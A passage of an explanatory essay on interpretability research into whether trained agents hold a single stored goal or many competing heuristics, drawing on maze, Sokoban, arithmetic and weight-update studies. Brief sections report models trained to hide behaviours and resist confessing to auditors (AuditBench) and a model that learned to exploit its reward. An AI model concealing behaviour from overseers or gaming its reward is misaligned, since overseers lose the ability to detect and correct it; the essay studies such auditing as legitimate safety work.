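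If the robot's behaviour comes from a balance, no such edit exists. Researchers would instead need a list of its heuristics, the conditions that activate each one, and the rule that combines their bids. For the toy mouse, the list has two entries, the cheese bid and the corner bid. Researchers can use these to calculate the distance at which the bids are equal, although the mouse does not store that distance. Editing one heuristic would change the distance, but it would not affect behaviour in situations where that heuristic was inactive.

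A single stored objective would make safety checks much simpler, because an auditor could read it once and know what the agent was pursuing in every situation. If the agent instead has 100 heuristics, an auditor who has found 99 of them could still be surprised by what it does when a situation activates the last one.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The maze network that goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others has 3.5 million weights in 15 layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called *channels*, each laid out roughly like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 activations in all. They picked out by eye 11 channels that were most active where the cheese was.

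To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely by carrying information about the position of the cheese, but they must carry some other information too.

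A broader version of the test gave a less clear result. Mini and colleagues measured how much the swap changed the action probabilities at every open square of 30 mazes, not just at the forks. The average change was 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place, so most of the effect remained when the cheese hadn't moved. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. An average over all squares may hide large changes at a few important ones, but Mini and colleagues agree that the result is weaker than one would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

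They then set a single activation in one of the channels to a high value, at the grid point that matched another part of the maze. The network often went there and ignored the real cheese, though the edit didn't work for some locations.

To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to a target square, so that long and short routes could be compared. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because the probabilities multiply, the chance of going straight to the target on a ten-step route with these probabilities at every step would double, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. Both chances are low partly because a single hesitation counts as a failure. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that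 the network also locates the cheese through circuits that the researchers didn't find.

### A goal or a map

Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. Their experiments support something narrower, namely that the channels encode where the cheese is.

The best evidence for the narrower reading comes from another of their edits. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and took the difference in activations as a "cheese vector". When they subtracted this vector in 100 mazes, the network became much less likely to head for the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector encoded how strongly cheese attracts the network, it should work wherever the cheese is. Adding it should also have strengthened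 the attraction, but it had no effect, though the attraction may already have been at full strength.

The channels are therefore more like leptin than like a set point. They carry information about the present state. The tendency to approach cheese must lie in the connections that turn this information into movement. Editing a channel can still redirect the network, just as warming a thermostat's sensor can make a room colder without changing the thermostat's setting.

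The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. A competing pull towards the corner would explain this, because the network has to take many steps away from the corner to reach a target far from that path. The result also partly tests whether the network pursues only cheese but often fails to detect it in unfamiliar places. The researchers wrote a strong signal directly into the channels, and the network still tended not to go to remote targets, so poor detection in the earlier layers can't be the reason. Later layers could still misread a signal in an unusual place, or other channels that showed no cheese there could have counteracted the edit.

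Researchers would have to weaken a competing pull to test for it more directly. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose path reached further into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the network towards the corner, and this effect combined with the effect of subtracting the cheese vector, as one would expect of two separate influences. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the network less likely to go to the corner. They could therefore strengthen this pull but not weaken it, and nobody has yet checked whether halving it makes the network go further for cheese.

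### Plans inside a puzzle-solver

The best internal evidence for planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull the boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network with memory that had learned the game without a built-in model of it.

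Researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read one property from a network's activations, on a network that played a box-pushing game. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's movements. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate, so the network was using the time to improve its plan.

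The researchers then built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in 200 levels and for a box in the other 200. The researchers edited the activations so that the network would represent itself as taking the long route. Edits to the network's last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

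In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network of the same design and found that it stores its plan in individual "path channels", each of which represents a direction. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box there will go right. When they erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier moves, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent, while erasing 37 channels of other kinds lowered it by only 10.5 per cent.

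The network builds its plan with simple local rules. Some weights start a short piece of route at each box and each target, and others extend each piece one square at a time. An obstacle creates negative activation, which spreads back along the route and erases it. When two routes conflict, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active, much as in the lamprey's brain. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

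Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, meaning it has learned to search for good plans. They regard the activations in the path channels as a kind of learned value function, but it differs from the training reward. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1 in training, yet the path channels don't record the length of a plan. The network tends to choose short routes because the two ends of a short route meet sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. An auditor who saw the network choose short routes and searched its plans for a stored penalty per step would not find one.

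It is less clear whether the network also represents an objective. It forms plans and discards bad ones, but "boxes on targets" seems to be built into the weights that start routes at boxes and targets. The description includes no separate encoding of the goal that someone could change to "boxes in corners". Sokoban also rewards only one kind of success, so the network didn't need several goals, and studying it can't show how it would combine them.

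Some evidence suggests that language models have plans too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to recover an agent's position, its goal's location and its planned sequence of actions. But as with the cheese channels, the agent may represent the goal's location without that representation causing it to go there.

### Traits that a single vector can change

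Some quite general tendencies of language models have a compact form. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which researchers can extract using only a description of a personality trait. Each vector is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. Subtracting this vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Other researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions, and found they could combine them.

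A vector that makes a model more agreeable in many situations is closer to a very broad heuristic than to a goal, because it doesn't specify an outcome for the model to bring about. Such vectors can be added together, much as bids can. The same goes for the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in models with emergent misalignment.

Any two groups of activations have a difference between their averages, so the method will give researchers a vector for any trait they can describe, even one the model doesn't use. They can show that the model uses the vector only by adding and subtracting it and observing the effects. To tell a broad heuristic from part of a stored objective, they would also have to check whether those effects stay the same across very different situations.

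### Arithmetic without an algorithm

The clearest case of many local rules comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, argues that language models do arithmetic mostly with a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using the method children learn in school or memorising the answers. Each *neuron* (a single unit in the network) in the bag responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and promotes certain answers. The paper examined several models, including Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, on the four basic operations. For each operation, it identified the neurons that mattered most to the answer and sorted them by the pattern of numbers that activated them.

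Suppose a model has to add 47 and 36. One neuron recognises that the answer is in the eighties and adds 4 to the score of every number from 80 to 89. Another recognises that the last digits add up to 13 and adds 4 to every number that ends in 3. Only 83 gets both. If the model chooses among the numbers from 0 to 199 by softmax, it gives 83 a probability of 64 per cent, although neither neuron encodes 83. Without the second neuron, the probability of 83 drops to 7 per cent. (The scores are invented, but real models combine their neurons' contributions in broadly this way.)

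*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarises experiments that disabled the arithmetic neurons of real models. Arithmetic got far worse, while many other abilities suffered much less. In the toy example, disabling one neuron does nearly as much damage as deleting a stored answer would. The damage from disabling a part therefore can't show whether that part held a target or was one of many influences, and the same is true of Sokoban's path channels.

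These arithmetic results show that a network can reach one definite answer from partial influences, which is the fast balance that shard theory requires. They don't show that values take the same form, because arithmetic is a skill rather than a value. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that clearly affected the answer but fitted none of their categories. These could be unrecognised heuristics or parts of a more general method.

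### Shards as recurring changes to the weights

Pope and Turner defined shards as heuristics that grew from similar past reinforcement. In a short 2025 post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori proposed a way to turn this definition into a computation, but described the choices involved as somewhat arbitrary.

The arithmetic of a single update shows why the idea is promising. For one layer of weights and one decision, the REINFORCE update has the form

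change in weights = *α*(*R* − *b*) × **u****v**ᵀ

Here **v** is the list of activations that entered the layer at that moment, and **u** is the direction in which its output should change to make the action more likely. If the network later meets a situation with activations **h**, the update alters the layer's output by

*α*(*R* − *b*) × (**v** · **h**) × **u**

The product **v** · **h** is large when the new activations resemble the old ones and zero when they have nothing in common. Each update therefore has the form of the heuristic "in situations like **v**, lean towards **u**". *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the main component of the total change that reinforcement learning makes to a layer in the same way.

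Drori proposes training a *sparse autoencoder* on many weight updates to find directions that recur. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of directions, such that each example is roughly a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers normally train these networks on activations, but here each example would be a weight update. Drori would call each direction in the dictionary a shard. The updates that use a direction would be its "similar reinforcement events", and one update could contribute to several shards.

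The first practical obstacle is storage. At two bytes per number, 100,000 updates to a network with a billion weights take up 200 terabytes. Drori suggests studying only some of the weights, or training the dictionary during the reinforcement learning and keeping only the latest updates. The dictionary would also be enormous, since with 10,000 entries its encoder and decoder would contain 20 trillion numbers. A method called L3D shrinks the dictionary by describing each direction with far fewer numbers. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), L3D already learns its directions by reconstructing gradients, so it is a natural starting point.

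The remaining obstacle is that updates may not break down into a few shared directions. Drori hoped they would, partly because Mukherjee and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a language model's weights. Later work makes that finding less encouraging. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step. Most of them stay the same because the number format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008 to register, which is 26 times a typical step of 0.000003. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the changes spread to more weights as training goes on, and that separately trained models change in different directions.

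However, a single direction can involve every weight in the network and still be one entry in the dictionary, so the number of changed weights matters less than the number of directions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that control robots. In the parts that changed most, reinforcement learning altered many weights, but a few directions accounted for nearly all of the change and produced a disproportionate share of the improvement. This result is more favorable to Drori, but it describes the total change and doesn't show whether individual updates keep reusing the same directions. They may not always do so. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of change early and late in training and found that it drifted more in a model that had learned to exploit its reward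 than in one that hadn't.

No one seems to have published a test of Drori's proposal on reinforcement learning. The closest attempt, Rosser's *Gradient Atoms* (2026), used supervised fine-tuning instead. Rosser calculated the gradient for each of 5,000 training examples, compressed each one to 6,800 numbers, and learned a dictionary of 500 "atoms" from them. To check an atom, Rosser measured how well the original gradients of its top 20 examples agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5, and only 43 scored above 0.1. The highest-scoring atoms corresponded to types of task, such as answering short factual questions, correcting grammar and doing simple arithmetic.

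Rosser then added some of these directions to the model's weights. Adding one atom raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33 to 94 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0. Another atom stopped the model from asking for missing input, which it had done in half its answers. Agreement among the examples predicted these effects poorly, since the bulleted-list atom scored only 0.103 for agreement. Some of the suppression may also reflect general damage, because the model became incoherent when pushed far enough along at least one direction.

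These atoms are not yet shards in Drori's sense. They describe what a set of examples would teach one fixed version of the model, whereas a shard develops over many versions. They also mostly capture formats and types of task, not anything the model pursues. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) used a smaller, related method to study how models choose German articles. That method compresses a gradient to a single number and turns the number back into a weight change.

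Even a successful version would leave two gaps. Training on a language model's behaviour may mainly strengthen tendencies the model acquired in pretraining, in which case the updates would show which tendencies grew but not how strong they were before. A dictionary of shards also wouldn't include the rule that combines them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the full list that a balance requires. The researchers split the weights of a small language model, with 67 million parameters, into simple components that add up to the original. A second network estimates which components matter for each input. The decomposition is trained to preserve the model's behaviour even when the supposedly unimportant components are removed in the most harmful combinations. This produces a list of components and the conditions under which each is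 needed, which the researchers used to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. They suggest expressing training updates in terms of such components but haven't yet done it. Their model had only learned to predict text, so the work doesn't test values built by reinforcement.

### When a search finds nothing

A failed search for a stored objective is stronger evidence that a network has none if the search method usually finds objectives that exist. Suppose a researcher thinks a network is as likely to have a stored objective as not, and uses a method that finds 60 per cent of such objectives and never reports one that isn't there. After a failed search, the probability that the network has an objective falls from 50 to 29 per cent. With a method that finds only 20 per cent, it falls to 44 per cent.

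Researchers can test how well tools uncover behaviours they planted themselves, but for goals that arise in ordinary training they have no known answer to check against. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours and an AI investigator that tries to uncover them with various tools. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its answers. Some tools that worked well alone were much less useful when the investigator used them. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Behaviours were easier to uncover when planted through documents rather than demonstrations, and harder when the model had been trained more thoroughly not to confess.

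A search can also miss things even in networks that researchers understand unusually well. Mini and colleagues evidently missed some of the circuits that locate the cheese, and Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 channels. Finding many heuristics doesn't rule out a stored goal either, since a network could use heuristics for routine decisions and the goal only when the heuristics conflict.

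### When a search finds one target

The opposite mistake is to find one target and assume it is everything the agent pursues. Someone who edited the cheese channels only for squares near the path to the corner would see the network move to the chosen square almost every time, and might conclude that the channels held its goal. Tests on squares further from that path show that other influences remain. An auditor who found the tidiness shard's representation of the desk could make the same mistake.

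If a developer found an encoding of "help the user" and confirmed that it controlled a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations, they might not look for heuristics that become active only when the model runs unsupervised for hours. Finding the encoding would still be useful, but the developer would need to know in which situations it controls behaviour.

### An experiment that could tell the accounts apart

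A good test would compare two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour by making an edit that affects them differently. Suppose a network learns to move around rooms that each contain a piece of cheese and a coin. In every room, the cheese gives a reward of 2 and the coin gives 1, and the network can reach only one of them. Half the rooms are red and half are blue. The two kinds look very different, and the network trains on them in separate stages.

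The network might learn one objective that values cheese at 2 and coins at 1, or separate heuristics for red and blue rooms that happen to have the same strengths. If it chooses by softmax with a temperature of 0.5, it goes to the coin 12 per cent of the time in either case, in rooms of both colours.

Researchers now search for an edit that raises the coin's score from 1 to 3, using only red rooms. They also train a separate output to report where each object is, and they discard any edit that changes these reports, so that they don't mistake a change in perception for a change in wanting. Then they apply the same edit in blue rooms and in rooms that are half red and half blue, where each set of heuristics might be half active.

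| Room | Coin chosen before the edit | After the edit, one objective | After the edit, separate heuristics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Half red, half blue | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| Blue | 12% | 88% | 12% |

The researchers would need a control to show that their search can find a stored goal. They could train another network that receives its goal as an input, such as a symbol for cheese or coin, so that a stored goal certainly exists. If they couldn't find an edit that carried over from red to blue rooms in that network, failing to find one in the original network would be weak evidence that it has no single stored goal.

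A failure could also mean that the network holds two copies of the same objective, one for each kind of room. Two copies that someone can edit separately aren't a single encoding by the strict definition. An auditor who found only one would still be wrong about half the rooms.

An edit that carried over perfectly would not be enough to show that the network stores a single goal, because one coin heuristic active in every room would give the same result. Researchers could next add a lever that releases a coin from a machine, and let the network learn, without any reward, what the lever does. If the edit also made the network pull the lever more often, the edit must affect how the network grades predicted outcomes, not just how strongly it moves towards things that look like coins. But one shard that uses a planner could also produce this result. To show that the network represents an objective,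 the researchers would have to repeat the test with other objects and show that one encoding governs every trade-off between them.

The mixed accounts predict different patterns. If Ruthenis is right that planners compile their heuristics into one goal, edits should carry over to other situations poorly early in training and better later, until a single encoding controls all the trade-offs. If Turner is right, each shard may come to cover more situations, so edits to it would also carry over better, but changing how the network trades cheese for coins would still require editing several shards. An agent with fixed thresholds would respond to the edit in most situations but not near a threshold. With its battery below 10 per cent, for example, it would ignore both the cheese and the coin and return to its dock.
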